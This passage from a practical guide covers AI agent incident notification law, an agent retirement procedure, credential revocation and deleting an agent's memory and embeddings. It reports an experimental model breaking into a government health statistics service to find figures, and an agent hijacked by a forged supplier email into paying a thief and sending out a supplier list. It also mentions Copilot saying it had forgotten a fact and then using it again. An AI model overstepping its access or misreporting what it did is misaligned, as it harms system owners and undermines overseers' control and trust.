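While the engineer cancels tokens, somebody else at the pump firm has to work out whom to notify. The duty to notify usually depends on the harm, the organisation's sector, and whether the organisation built the system or only uses it. Few laws make it depend on whether an agent was involved. If an agent emails a list of patients to a stranger, the hospital has the same duty to notify as if a clerk had done it.

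### Six laws and their deadlines

The table simplifies four EU laws and two US state laws, as they stood in late 2026. The GDPR is the EU's data protection law, NIS2 is its cybersecurity directive for important sectors, and DORA covers digital security at financial firms.

| Law | Trigger | Who notifies | Recipient | Deadline | Applies now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Personal-data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Controller (whoever decides why and how to use the data) | Data protection authority; also the people affected, if the risk to them is high | Authority: 72 hours from awareness, where feasible. People: without undue delay | Yes |
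| NIS2 | Significant incident | Essential and important entities in listed sectors | National incident response team or other authority | Early warning 24 hours and fuller notice 72 hours from awareness; final report a month after the fuller notice | Yes, through national laws |
| DORA | Major technology-related incident | Financial firms | Their supervisor | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of awareness; two later reports | Yes |
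| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk AI system | Provider | Market surveillance authority where it happened | As soon as a causal link is reasonably likely, and within 15 days of awareness; 10 for a death, 2 for the widest or critical-infrastructure cases | Not in practice |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Developers of frontier models (the largest AI models) | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes |
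| New York's RAISE Act | Serious safety incident with a frontier model | Frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed rules that define them won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Once they do, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, and then the authority.

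The two state laws will rarely matter to a company that only uses an agent. A stolen supplier payment, for example, falls far short of a critical safety incident under SB 53. Those incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

The GDPR deadline may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to 96 hours and limiting the duty to notify to breaches likely to cause a high risk. A firm should check the current text before it writes a deadline into its plan.

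### Which clocks start for the purchasing agent?

Suppose the forged Keller email also told the agent to send the thief a supplier list. The list contains the names and phone numbers of 140 people, and the bank details of the 12 of them who trade under their own names. Keller rings at 09:00 on 13 March to say it hasn't been paid. At 15:00 the engineer finds the outgoing email with the list attached.

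The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities, treats a controller as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The Board allows a short investigation first. At 09:00 the firm knows only that a payment has gone missing, so the GDPR notification period starts at 15:00.

| Whom to tell | Does a legal clock start? | Latest time |
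|---|---|---|
| The bank | The firm shouldn't wait for one, because the money may soon be out of reach | Immediately |
| Data protection authority | Yes, because the list could help someone commit fraud | 15:00 on 16 March |
| The 12 sole traders | Probably, because the thief has their bank details | Without undue delay, ideally that afternoon |
| National incident response team | Only if NIS2 covers the firm and the incident is significant | 15:00 on 14 March for an early warning |
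| Keller, other suppliers and the insurer | Depends on each contract | As agreed |

NIS2 could well cover a pump manufacturer, because its sectors include machinery manufacturing and it generally applies to firms with at least 50 employees. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the firm, or considerable damage to others. Two payments of €450 are far too small to meet that test, but the agent could have sent far more. The firm should record why it judged the incident significant or not. If it can't decide within 24 hours, sending a short warning is safer, and NIS2 lets firms report lesser incidents voluntarily.

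DORA doesn't apply to the pump firm, though it could apply to a bank whose own agent was hijacked. The purchasing agent probably isn't high-risk, so Article 73 imposes no duty either.

It is harder to establish when a firm became aware of an incident if its staff know different things. Suppose the night analyst saw the outgoing email on 11 March but took it for an ordinary quotation request. The firm could reasonably argue that it became aware later. Its case would be much weaker if the analyst had recognised the supplier list and the warning had then sat in a manager's inbox for two days. OpenAI had a similar gap between teams before the Hugging Face attack. A plan should therefore require anyone who suspects a data leak to tell the incident lead at once, and require that the time be recorded.

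### What the first notice can contain

The firm can report the hijack before it knows how the hijack worked. Under the GDPR, the report must give the nature of the breach, the approximate numbers of people and records affected, a contact, the likely consequences, and the measures taken or planned. The controller can supply missing details in stages. Under NIS2, the early warning needs to indicate little more than whether someone may have acted maliciously and whether other countries could be affected.

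By the evening of 13 March, the firm could send the data protection authority a notice with these points:

- Confirmed: an AI agent emailed a supplier list to an outsider on 11 March. The list names 140 people and gives bank details for 12 of them.
- Suspected: a forged supplier email caused this.
- Not yet checked: whether the agent sent other files or exposed any passwords.
- Done so far: the firm has stopped the agent, cancelled its access and begun warning the 12 sole traders.
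- Next update: 17 March, from a named person.

The third point needs careful wording. A recipient who reads "We have found no evidence that passwords were exposed" might feel reassured and decide not to change their passwords, even if nobody has looked for evidence.

### What a deployer needs from its providers

If the leak happens at an outside company, the firm depends on that company to report it. Under the GDPR, a processor, which handles personal data on a controller's behalf, must notify the controller without undue delay. The Board's guidance treats the controller as aware of the leak once the processor has informed it. This keeps the pump firm from missing a deadline it couldn't have known about, but leaves the people on the list unprotected while the processor investigates. The contract should therefore state how many hours the processor has to notify the firm.

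| Term | What the contract should require |
|---|---|
| Prompt notice | A call and a written notice within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion, then regular updates |
| Access to logs | Prompts, tool calls, logins and token exchanges for the firm's account, in a readable format, within a day of a request |
| Preservation of evidence | An immediate halt to routine deletion when either side reports an incident, and copies of the affected stores |
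| Help with revocation | A night line that accepts calls from the duty responder, cancels tokens within an hour, including any passed on to others, and confirms this in writing |

The notice term should cover harmful agent behaviour as well as a "security breach". Otherwise, a provider could argue that an incident involving a runaway agent with valid credentials isn't a breach. The term should also require updates, because early reports can understate the damage, as they did in the Drift thefts.

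A small manufacturer probably can't negotiate these terms with a large model company. It can still compare standard terms before buying, keep its own logs of what it sends and receives, and give providers only credentials that it can cancel without their help. It has more bargaining power with the memory vendor and the search service, which also hold more of its data.

### The Medicare portal

Contracts don't help when someone else's agent breaks in, as happened to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Times are in Australian eastern time.

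| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 04:00–05:00 | An OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident |
| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emailed a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 14:12 | Staff found the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability |
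| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator had learned of the incident |

Discovery therefore took up to 54 days, and notification took at least another 29. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* (2026) reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's figure of 84 days, which counts from 18 June, the US date when the agent got in.

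OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to the statement, as relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), an experimental internal model without the full public safeguards was researching spending on skin medicines in Victoria. It struggled to find the figures, discovered a way into the service and searched technical information and source code for them. OpenAI found the activity in a review of older training runs that it began after the Hugging Face incident. The review also identified activity at three other Australian bodies, though some of it involved only public data.

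At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave two reasons for the delay. He said OpenAI wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his other reason, that staff saw a technical problem and looked for technical contacts. Kwon said the company had learned it was "better to inform even with partial information".

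The first notice was unreliable despite the extra weeks. The September email said OpenAI's review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the statement 18 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. According to both accounts, OpenAI found no access to patients' records.

The government was slow too, taking nine days after the email arrived to get it to the Prime Minister's office. Tom's Hardware reports that the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. OpenAI could have avoided much of this delay by also phoning the national cyber security centre.

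It isn't clear that any law required OpenAI to send the email. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents. After an earlier incident, OpenAI had complained that the industry lacked a clear reporting standard, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

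The six laws in the first table would probably not have closed this gap. The Medicare incident apparently exposed no personal data and injured nobody. Under a law like NIS2, the duty to report would have fallen on Services Australia, which didn't know about the break-in until September. None of the six clearly requires developers to tell an organisation when their agent has broken into its systems.

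Australia plans to change its own rules. On 10 November Albanese published 18 recommendations from a rapid review, but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a blog post that quotes the government's documents. The government accepted all 18 and plans to introduce legislation in 2027. The third recommendation only asks it to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, which would include misaligned behaviour (actions an AI system's users or developers didn't intend). Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee had already recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents. These experts could help with incidents that the victim can't see.

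### Early notice without a flood

The Medicare case is a strong argument for telling the affected organisation early. The flaw let an outsider run commands on the server without a password, and it was still there on 15 September. OpenAI knew about it for at least 29 days before Services Australia did, so an attacker could have used it in that time. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the break-in without the email. Hugging Face disclosed its own intrusion before it knew who was responsible.

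But serious cases are harder to spot when there are many early reports. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. If one run in a million looked suspicious, each billion runs would produce a thousand reports. If OpenAI sent them all unchecked, serious cases could end up among false alarms in an inbox that already receives hoaxes.

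A different notification threshold for each recipient makes sense. The affected organisation should hear as soon as a person has checked the record and found a reasonable sign of unauthorised access, even if the cause is unknown. KBC reports that OpenAI alerted New South Wales to a later hack within 48 hours, so prompt notice is feasible at least sometimes. Authorities should hear quickly about serious cases, while less serious ones can go into a periodic summary. If Australia's new law put every misaligned action under one short deadline, it would probably produce a flood of reports. The two-stage notice in NIS2 is a better model, although one well-documented case can't show where the threshold should be.

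Public disclosure can reasonably wait longer, because announcing an unfixed vulnerability helps attackers. Tom's Hardware describes a "Slow Track" in OpenAI's reporting framework for incidents that affect third parties. Such a track may justify delaying a blog post, but not delaying a private warning to the organisation that has to fix the flaw.

Fear of punishment may also delay reports. Under NIS2, notifying an authority doesn't by itself increase an organisation's liability. According to Bot Mutiny, the Australian review suggests exploring similar protections for companies that report incidents and near misses. Such protection should cover the act of reporting but not the harm itself, or a company could escape the consequences of a careless test by reporting it.

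Pritchard's firm must also be able to receive a warning. It should publish a security address and a phone number, and someone who can reach the duty responder should monitor both. The engineer can test this by sending a harmless report at 02:42 on a Saturday and timing the reply.

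## How is a retired agent's access removed for good?

An organisation retires an agent that it no longer needs or trusts. Afterwards, nobody should be able to use the agent's access, and the people who relied on its work should have another way to get that work done.

### When to retire an agent

| Trigger | Example for the purchasing agent | Type of retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Ended project | The firm hands its purchasing to an outside buyer | Planned |
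| Departed sponsor with no successor | Pritchard leaves and nobody accepts the agent by the deadline | Planned, with payments already suspended |
| Disuse | The agent places no orders for a full purchasing cycle | Planned |
| Replacement | A new order system takes over its work | Planned |
| Withdrawn model | The provider announces an end date for the model | Planned, if the notice is long enough |
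| Incident | Responders can't establish what an attacker changed | Emergency |

After the agent's model is withdrawn, the order secret still works for anyone who has a copy. Staff may assume there is nothing left to do because the agent can't choose any more actions without its model.

A replacement needs a fixed changeover date, or the old and new systems might both pay the same invoice. The new system also needs its own credentials, because if it reuses the old agent's order secret, the engineer can't cancel the old agent's access without stopping the new system too.

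AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance* recommends quarterly reviews to find agents to retire. It gives every agent one of five states: development, pilot, production, deprecated or decommissioned. A deprecated agent has a scheduled end, and nobody may connect anything new to it. The ban on new connections is worth copying because it stops the warehouse from building a new report that relies on delivery dates the agent will soon stop supplying.

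For planned retirements, AWS recommends an automated runbook, a fixed sequence of steps that software carries out. For emergencies, it recommends a termination switch that immediately revokes the agent's permissions and halts it. The firm needs both because a planned retirement keeps the agent working until everything that depends on it has moved off it, while in an emergency the firm ends the agent's access first and deals with the disruption afterwards.

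### The procedure for the purchasing agent

Suppose Pritchard decides at the January review that a new order system will take over purchasing on 1 February. The engineer could retire the agent in this order:

| Step | For the purchasing agent | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify dependants | Find out who uses the delivery dates and the list of paid invoices | Next |
| 2. Stop new work | Send new orders and invoices to the new system | At once |
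| 3. Settle pending work | Pay, cancel or hand over open orders and invoices | Later |
| 4. Remove triggers | Delete the 02:00 timer and the supplier-mail trigger | At once |
| 5. Block new tokens | Make the authorization server refuse renewals and exchanges for all three agents | At once |
| 6. Revoke existing grants | Cancel the mail grant, payment token and order secret; end open sessions; remove access to the vault | At once |
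| 7. Delete accounts and trust relationships | Remove the agents' identities and any rule that lets them into another cloud | Later |
| 8. Rotate shared secrets | Replace the catalogue and model keys | Next |
| 9. Update the registry | Change the status to "retired" and attach the proof | Later |

The engineer starts by identifying the agent's dependants because its activity is easiest to study while it is still running. IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* reports that Guy Bourgault of Concentrix, a technology services company, recommends auditing the agent's last 60 days. For the purchasing agent, the audit would show that finance uses the invoice list each month. It could miss the warehouse's quarterly stock count, so the engineer should also ask each department how it uses the agent.

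The engineer has to stop new work before settling pending work, or the list of open invoices will never be empty. The payment sub-agent needs its token and the two o'clock timer to pay the remaining invoices, so both stay in place until it has finished. If only a few invoices are open, finance could pay them by hand and the engineer could move on sooner.

The engineer removes the agent's triggers before its credentials because a forgotten timer would keep starting the agent every night, and its failed requests would look much like an intruder trying an old key. The engineer then blocks new tokens before revoking the existing ones, so nobody can exchange a live token for a fresh one.

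The engineer revokes the agent's OAuth tokens before deleting its registration because a revocation request has to come from the software that received the token. If the engineer deletes the registration first, the firm may be unable to make that request and may also lose its list of what the agent could access.

Shared secrets take longer to remove because other software depends on them. If the design department's parts finder uses the same catalogue key as the agent, the engineer has to issue a new key, move the parts finder to it, check that it works and then cancel the old one. This only works after step 6, because until then the agent could read the new key from the vault. IT Brew reports that Shanti Greene of the AI company AnswerRocket advises giving every agent a unique key. The engineer would then only have to cancel that key.

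The engineer closes the registry entry last because they refer to it while removing the agent's access. If the entry were marked "retired" on the first day, a responder who saw one of the agent's tokens in use might dismiss the alert as a mistake.

In an emergency, responders contain the agent as they would in any other incident, without waiting for dependants to move off it or invoices to clear. Then they warn the warehouse and finance, and cancel the shared keys even though the parts finder will stop working until it gets a new key. People settle the open invoices by hand. Responders still remove the accounts late in the process, because they need to copy the evidence in them first.

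### What AWS and the Australian Government recommend

AWS's runbook removes the agent's resources, revokes its permissions, updates the registry and notifies dependent systems. AWS recommends analyzing dependencies first so that removing the agent doesn't break other systems. Automating these steps is sensible because a busy engineer can skip an item on a checklist. But a runbook only works on systems that accept its commands, so someone may still have to contact the memory vendor directly. AWS rates the risk of neglecting this practice as "high" but gives no data. Its guidance also doesn't include a test to confirm that the agent's access has ended.

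The Australian Government's addendum on agentic AI extends the technical standard its agencies use for AI systems. Criterion 147 of that standard already required agencies to securely decommission or repurpose all computing resources dedicated to a system, including shared components. For agents, the addendum also requires agencies to shut down each agent's processes securely, decommission its own data and memory, and remove or repurpose the tools, logs and resources unique to it.

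The addendum's introduction gives lingering access and unintended agent activity as reasons for timely decommissioning. But the criterion doesn't mention credentials, and an agency could shut down every process and still leave a refresh token working. The instruction to remove or repurpose logs also needs care, because an agency may have to keep some of them. The criterion is a useful list of things to account for, but an agency needs its own procedure for ending access.

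### What deleting the code or disabling the account misses

Suppose the engineer skips the procedure, deletes the agent's code and disables the main agent's Entra account. Several routes could remain:

| What remains | Why it survives | Where to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh tokens | The issuer still honours the grant | At the issuer |
| Keys in other systems | The order system checks its own secret and never asks Entra | In each system that accepts a key |
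| Webhooks | Other services keep sending data to the agent's address | In each sending service |
| Scheduled jobs | The timer is in the cloud account, not in the code | In the cloud scheduler |
| Cross-cloud trust | A second cloud still accepts identities from the first | In the second cloud |
| Sub-agents | The payment sub-agent has its own identity and token | At each sub-agent's issuer |
| A supplier's access | The search service holds its own mail token | At the mail service, then with the supplier |

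A webhook is a standing instruction for one service to notify another whenever a particular event happens. For example, the order system might send the agent each supplier's delivery confirmation. If the firm later gives up the web address that received these messages, whoever registers it next could receive them.

Cross-cloud trust is easy to overlook because there is no password or key to find. Suppose the engineer gave the agent access to a stock forecast in Google Cloud by setting Google to accept the agent's Entra identity. In the IT Brew article, Will Pocknell of Insight, a technology company, warns that an organisation should remove such a setting when it retires the agent, to avoid accidentally giving something else more access. The danger is greatest with a broad rule, such as one that accepts any agent from the firm's Entra directory, because the next agent someone creates can then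 read the forecast too.

### Breaches through leftover access

In June 2026, attackers used an old credential to break into Klue, a company that gathers information on its customers' competitors. They added code to the service that connects Klue with its customers' systems, and collected the customers' access and refresh tokens. The *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, reports that more than a dozen organisations have confirmed they were affected.

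Datadog's *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) reports that Huntress, a security company among the victims, traced the break-in to a credential that Klue had created for a prototype integration and never decommissioned. Klue has confirmed less than this. CRN's *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* reports that Klue blamed a compromised "legacy credential". Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) identifies it as a previously compromised GitHub access token and says that investigators didn't find out how the attackers got it. If Huntress is right, cancelling that credential when the prototype ended would have closed this route into Klue.

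The Klue credential didn't belong to an AI agent. No documented breach appears to have come through access left behind by an AI agent that its operator had retired. This is weak reassurance, because organisations have only recently begun to use agents widely, and victims often don't publish which credential an attacker used.

The closest case involves SpyCloud, a security company affected by the Drift token thefts of August 2025. According to SpyCloud's *Salesloft Drift Incident*, the company was no longer a customer of Salesloft and Drift, but a token still connected Drift to its Salesforce data. SpyCloud cancelled the token when it learned of the thefts, and told its customers that data about their dealings with it had been exposed. The law firm Lowenstein describes the Salesloft Drift platform as having dozens of AI agents, but SpyCloud doesn't say whether it had used any of them, or how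 long before the thefts it had stopped being a customer.

A supplier can also retire an agent product after someone has stolen its users' tokens. Context.ai offered a workspace in which AI agents could act in users' other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), it found an intruder in its cloud systems in March 2026 and shut down the systems that ran the product. In April it learned that the intruder had probably stolen users' tokens before the shutdown, and had apparently used one to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, a web hosting company. Vercel wasn't a customer, but at least one employee had signed up with a work account and granted the product "Allow All" permissions. The Hacker News (2026) reports that someone claiming responsibility for the hack offered the stolen data for $2 million.

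Context.ai doesn't say whether the intruder used the token before or after the shutdown, so the case doesn't prove that a retired product's token let anyone in. The case still shows why a supplier should have its users' tokens cancelled before it closes an agent service. Vercel would have struggled to cancel the token itself, since a firm can't easily cancel access it doesn't know an employee has granted.

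OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for non-human identities (the accounts, keys and tokens that software uses) ranks "improper offboarding" first. This means failing to disable or remove an identity that is no longer needed. The ranking is based on how easily an attacker can exploit a weakness, how much harm it can do, how common it is and how hard it is to detect (The Hacker News, 2025).

Experts from five security companies ranked the OWASP NHI Top 10 using breach data, industry reports and their own experience (Skverer, 2025, *Introducing the OWASP NHI Top 10*). They scored each criterion from 1 to 3 (OWASP, *ランキング基準*, an unofficial Japanese translation of the criteria). They assumed that the organisation was already vulnerable and the worst outcome would follow, and they left out the likelihood of any particular attack. Improper offboarding's first place therefore doesn't mean that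 it causes the most breaches. The ranking is informed judgement from people whose employers sell security products, and it covers software identities in general. It is still a fair reason to check for forgotten credentials, which can work for years without anyone noticing.

### The waiting period

A firm can wait a few weeks before deleting the agent's accounts in step 7, keeping the agent disabled but recoverable. Bourgault recommends this, with an archive of the agent's prompts, knowledge and safeguards so that staff can restore it quickly. Pocknell describes cleaning up until it is almost "as if the agent never existed". A firm can do both in turn, as long as the final clean-up doesn't delete records the firm has to keep.

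If the agent is disabled before it is deleted, a missed dependant causes an inconvenience instead of a crisis. For example, if finance can't close its books without a report nobody mentioned, the engineer can bring the agent back for an afternoon. But somebody else might also bring it back, such as an attacker who has taken over an administrator's account. People may also forget the final deletion and leave the agent disabled indefinitely.

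Most of this risk disappears if the engineer keeps only the agent's identity, code and settings during the wait. The engineer should still revoke the credentials, delete the cross-cloud trust and rotate the shared keys at the start. Restoring the agent would then require new credentials and a new approval from Pritchard, which might take an hour. That delay is acceptable for a purchasing agent, but perhaps not for one that routes emergency calls.

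Neither AWS nor the Australian Government recommends how long to wait between disabling an agent and deleting it. Thirty days would suit the purchasing agent because it covers one month-end close. Microsoft's preview policy for inactive agents allows a year, which seems too long for an agent that was deliberately retired. The deletion should happen automatically on a set date unless the sponsor gives a reason to postpone it. After a hijack, the firm should skip the wait and keep only evidence copies, because restoring the agent's settings may also restore the attacker's changes.

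### Proving that the access has ended

As when closing an incident, the engineer should confirm that each service refuses the old credentials. Sending the same test request before revocation, when it should work, helps rule out other causes of a refusal, such as an outage or a mistyped address. The tests should include attempts to renew and exchange tokens, and the engineer should repeat them once the longest-lived access token has expired. The engineer has to keep the old credentials in a sealed part of the vault until the tests are over, and should then destroy them.

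Some leftovers need inspection instead. If Entra refuses to issue a token to the disabled agent, the engineer can't use that agent to test whether Google Cloud would still accept one. The trust rule could still be in place, so the engineer has to open Google Cloud's settings and confirm that it is gone.

During the waiting period, the platform team watches for any use of the agent's old identities. A search for one name in one log could miss this activity, because one application can appear under several names. Datadog found that Klue's product appeared in different fields of Salesforce's logs depending on the type of event, and that logins with a refresh token had their own label.

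Alerts are safer than a weekly check because attackers can act within minutes. The Klue attackers made nearly 1,000 queries in one 15-minute burst, according to the security company ReliaQuest, cited by CRN. A successful request from a retired agent is an incident, and the team should respond as it would to a stolen token. A refused request is also worth checking because it means that something or someone still has a copy of the credential.

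The retirement ends with a signed record. If the engineer revoked the purchasing agent's access on 15 February, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry on 17 March |
|---|---|
| Access tests | All five services accepted the test request before revocation and refused it on 15 February and 17 March |
| Inspections | No timer, webhook or trust rule remains; both sub-agents' identities deleted |
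| Later activity | One refused order request on 22 February, from an old test script, which the engineer deleted |
| Suppliers | The memory vendor and the search service confirmed in writing that they hold no working tokens |
| Dependants | The warehouse and finance closed February without the agent |
| Unresolved | None |
| Signatures | Pritchard, the engineer and a colleague from the platform team who repeated the tests |

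The third signature matters because the engineer who removed the access may test only the routes they remembered. The suppliers' confirmations are weaker evidence than a refused request, so the colleague should also check the mail service's list of connected applications. If the search service hasn't replied by 17 March, the agent's status in the registry should stay at "disabled" until it does.

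## What should happen to what a retired agent has learned?

Revoking the purchasing agent's access leaves its learned state in place. Learned state is anything the agent accumulated in use that can affect later behaviour. The supplier memory still contains bank details and Pritchard's past decisions, and the agent's notes are still on the server. The firm has to find every copy of this material, then delete it, archive it or pass it to a successor.

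### Where the copies are

A single fact can end up in several places. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, describe how a private detail from a conversation can pass into a summary, a search index and a user profile. For the purchasing agent, a full map might look like this:

| Place | Who answers for it | Likely contents | Means of disposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session history | Technical owner | Mail the agent read, Pritchard's instructions, tool results | Delete, after copying any records the firm must keep |
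| Summaries | Technical owner | Suppliers' habits, bank details, the agent's own conclusions | Delete with their sources |
| Vector store (the mail index) | Technical owner, through the search service | Embeddings, often with the original text beside them | Delete the embeddings, the text and the index |
| Self-written files and skills | Technical owner | Notes, scripts and rules for recurring tasks | Delete, or review for a successor |
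| Fine-tuned weights | Whoever trained them | Patterns and sometimes fragments of the training examples | Delete; retrain without the data if the firm still needs them |
| Provider caches | Model provider | Recent prompts and replies | Ask for deletion, or wait for the agreed expiry date |
| Evaluation sets | Technical owner | Real mails and invoices saved as tests | Delete, or replace the names and numbers |
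| Other agents' memories | Those agents' sponsors | Copied facts and summaries | Ask each sponsor to search and delete |
| Backups | Platform team and outside vendors | All of the above | Destroy the key if the backup has its own; otherwise let it expire |

The engineer will find the supplier memory, the mail index and the workspace through the registry, but is more likely to miss evaluation sets and other agents' memories. For example, the engineer may have saved fifty real invoices for testing, and an agent in the finance department may have copied some supplier notes. Searching every store for a few account numbers will find exact copies but not paraphrases.

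Logs also hold learned material. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) calls them a "shadow memory" in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). It warns that when one model is used for several kinds of work, its logs can collect personal data from all of them. It suggests that the shared model's logs record only the source and type of each request, while the organisation keeps the content in separate logs for each kind of work. The organisation has to arrange this with its model provider before it starts using the agent, because at retirement it can only ask what the provider still has and when it will expire.

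### Why asking the agent to forget doesn't work

Telling the agent to forget a supplier rarely removes the data, though it would be the quickest method. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems with up to three models each, using 50 invented dialogues with 135 requests to forget. To pass, a system had to have stored the fact, stop revealing it even under five kinds of trick question, and still remember unrelated facts. No system passed more than 1.5% of the requests, and most passed none.

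This is a demanding test, since one wrong answer about an unrelated fact fails the whole request. But the systems also did badly on direct questions, where the best memory system handled 40.6% correctly. Some systems could not delete anything and stored the request like any other message. One deleted information that nobody had asked it to forget, including a street address. When a user replaced an old value with a new one, systems running on the two stronger models usually gave the new one, but the old value was still in memory and attacks could extract it.

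*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) demonstrates similar failures in commercial products. In one example, a user removed a fact from Copilot's saved memories and asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot agreed, then used the fact in a later reply because it was still in the chat history. These are individual examples, not measured rates, but they show why the engineer should delete information from each store directly and then search that store to check that it is gone.

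### Deletion, key destruction and retraining

As in the Keller case, the engineer also has to delete whatever the agent derived from a record. Under Ohrimenko's rule, deleting a message means also deleting every reply that depends on it. A reply depends on a message if the model received that message when writing the reply, or received another reply that depends on it. In Ohrimenko's example, a user mentions living in Paris in the first of eight messages. The model used that message when it wrote messages 2, 4 and 8, so those three are deleted too and the other four stay.

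The rule can delete far more than intended. If a model always receives the previous exchange, every later message depends on the earlier ones, so deleting the first removes the whole conversation. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) likewise warns that deleting everything derived from one source can destroy material that other sources share. That loss matters a great deal while an agent is working, but the firm no longer needs most of the shared material after the agent retires, so retirement is the easiest time to delete thoroughly.

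Destroying the key to encrypted data makes the data unreadable, so nobody has to find and delete every copy. This is especially useful for backups, which are often hard to edit. But it works only if the encryption is sound, nobody has another copy of the key, and no readable copy of the data exists. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* offers encryption as one way to make old memory inaccessible to an AI system. For a retired agent, encryption alone isn't enough, because anyone who still has the key can read the memory.

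Neither method can remove one person's data from a model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. To do so, the firm can return to the model as it was before it learned from that person's data and retrain it without that data. Lin and colleagues call this prohibitively costly for a whole language model. It is much cheaper for an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model for a particular task. The alternative to retraining is machine unlearning, which alters the existing weights to remove the influence of particular data.

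### One supplier in three places

Suppose Anna Brandt, a sole trader, supplies the pump firm with seals. The agent's supplier memory contains her home address, mobile number and bank account, encrypted with a key used only for her records. An unencrypted weekly summary on the firm's server also contains her mobile number. The firm has also fine-tuned an adapter on 3,000 old emails so that the agent writes in the firm's house style, and 40 of those emails are Brandt's.

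The engineer destroys the key.

| Copy | State afterwards | What removes it | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted record | Unreadable, including in the vendor's backups | Nothing more, if no other copy of the key exists | Restore a backup and try to read the record |
| Unencrypted summary | Still readable | Delete the file and its backups | Search the server and a restored backup for her number |
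| Adapter | Still works and might reproduce her details | Delete the adapter and its saved versions; train any new one without her 40 mails | Confirm that no service can load the old adapter; search the new training file for her name |

Destroying the key makes only the first copy unreadable, because the agent decrypted the record before it wrote the summary, and the training software read Brandt's mails as ordinary text. If the engineer had encrypted the adapter file with a separate key, destroying that key would dispose of the entire adapter, but it couldn't remove Brandt's information and keep the house style.

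The separate key for Brandt's records also lets the firm erase them alone. If a single key protected the whole supplier memory, destroying that key would erase every supplier's records. That is fine when the firm retires the agent and has no further use for the memory, but not when one supplier asks for erasure while the agent is still working.

### What embeddings can reveal

Deleting old mail but keeping the mail index is unsafe, because text can be recovered from the embeddings in the index, even though they are only lists of numbers. Researchers showed this in 2023 with a method called vec2text. One model guesses the text behind a stolen embedding, and another repeatedly revises the guess by comparing its embedding with the stolen one. In the strongest reported setting, the method exactly recovered 92% of passages that were 32 tokens long, or roughly 25 words.

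In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied the method to two commercial embedding models and an older open one. They tried to recover 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories, with up to five rounds of correction. The table shows how many they recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Embedding model | General instructions | Health-related instructions |
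|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| GTR-base (open) | 11.1% | 14.8% |

These rates are lower than the 2023 result, but they don't show that embeddings have become safer, because the two experiments used different texts and settings. Many of the health questions probably have similar wording, which may have made them easier to guess. Elaasar and Lopes also didn't measure how often names or account numbers survived, and a supplier's mail is usually much longer than 80 characters. Even so, the attack recovered a quarter of short texts word for word, so embeddings aren't anonymous. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five graphics cards, which a determined thief could manage.

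Newer attacks need even less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, which requires no training and no stolen examples of text paired with its embedding. The attacker only needs to query the embedding model, and anyone can buy that access for a commercial model. The firm should therefore delete embeddings on the same date as the text they came from.

### What survives machine unlearning

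Unlearning methods usually train a model further to make it less likely to give the answers it should forget, while also training it on the ones it should keep. Researchers often test them on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Because the authors don't exist, a model can't have learned about them anywhere else.

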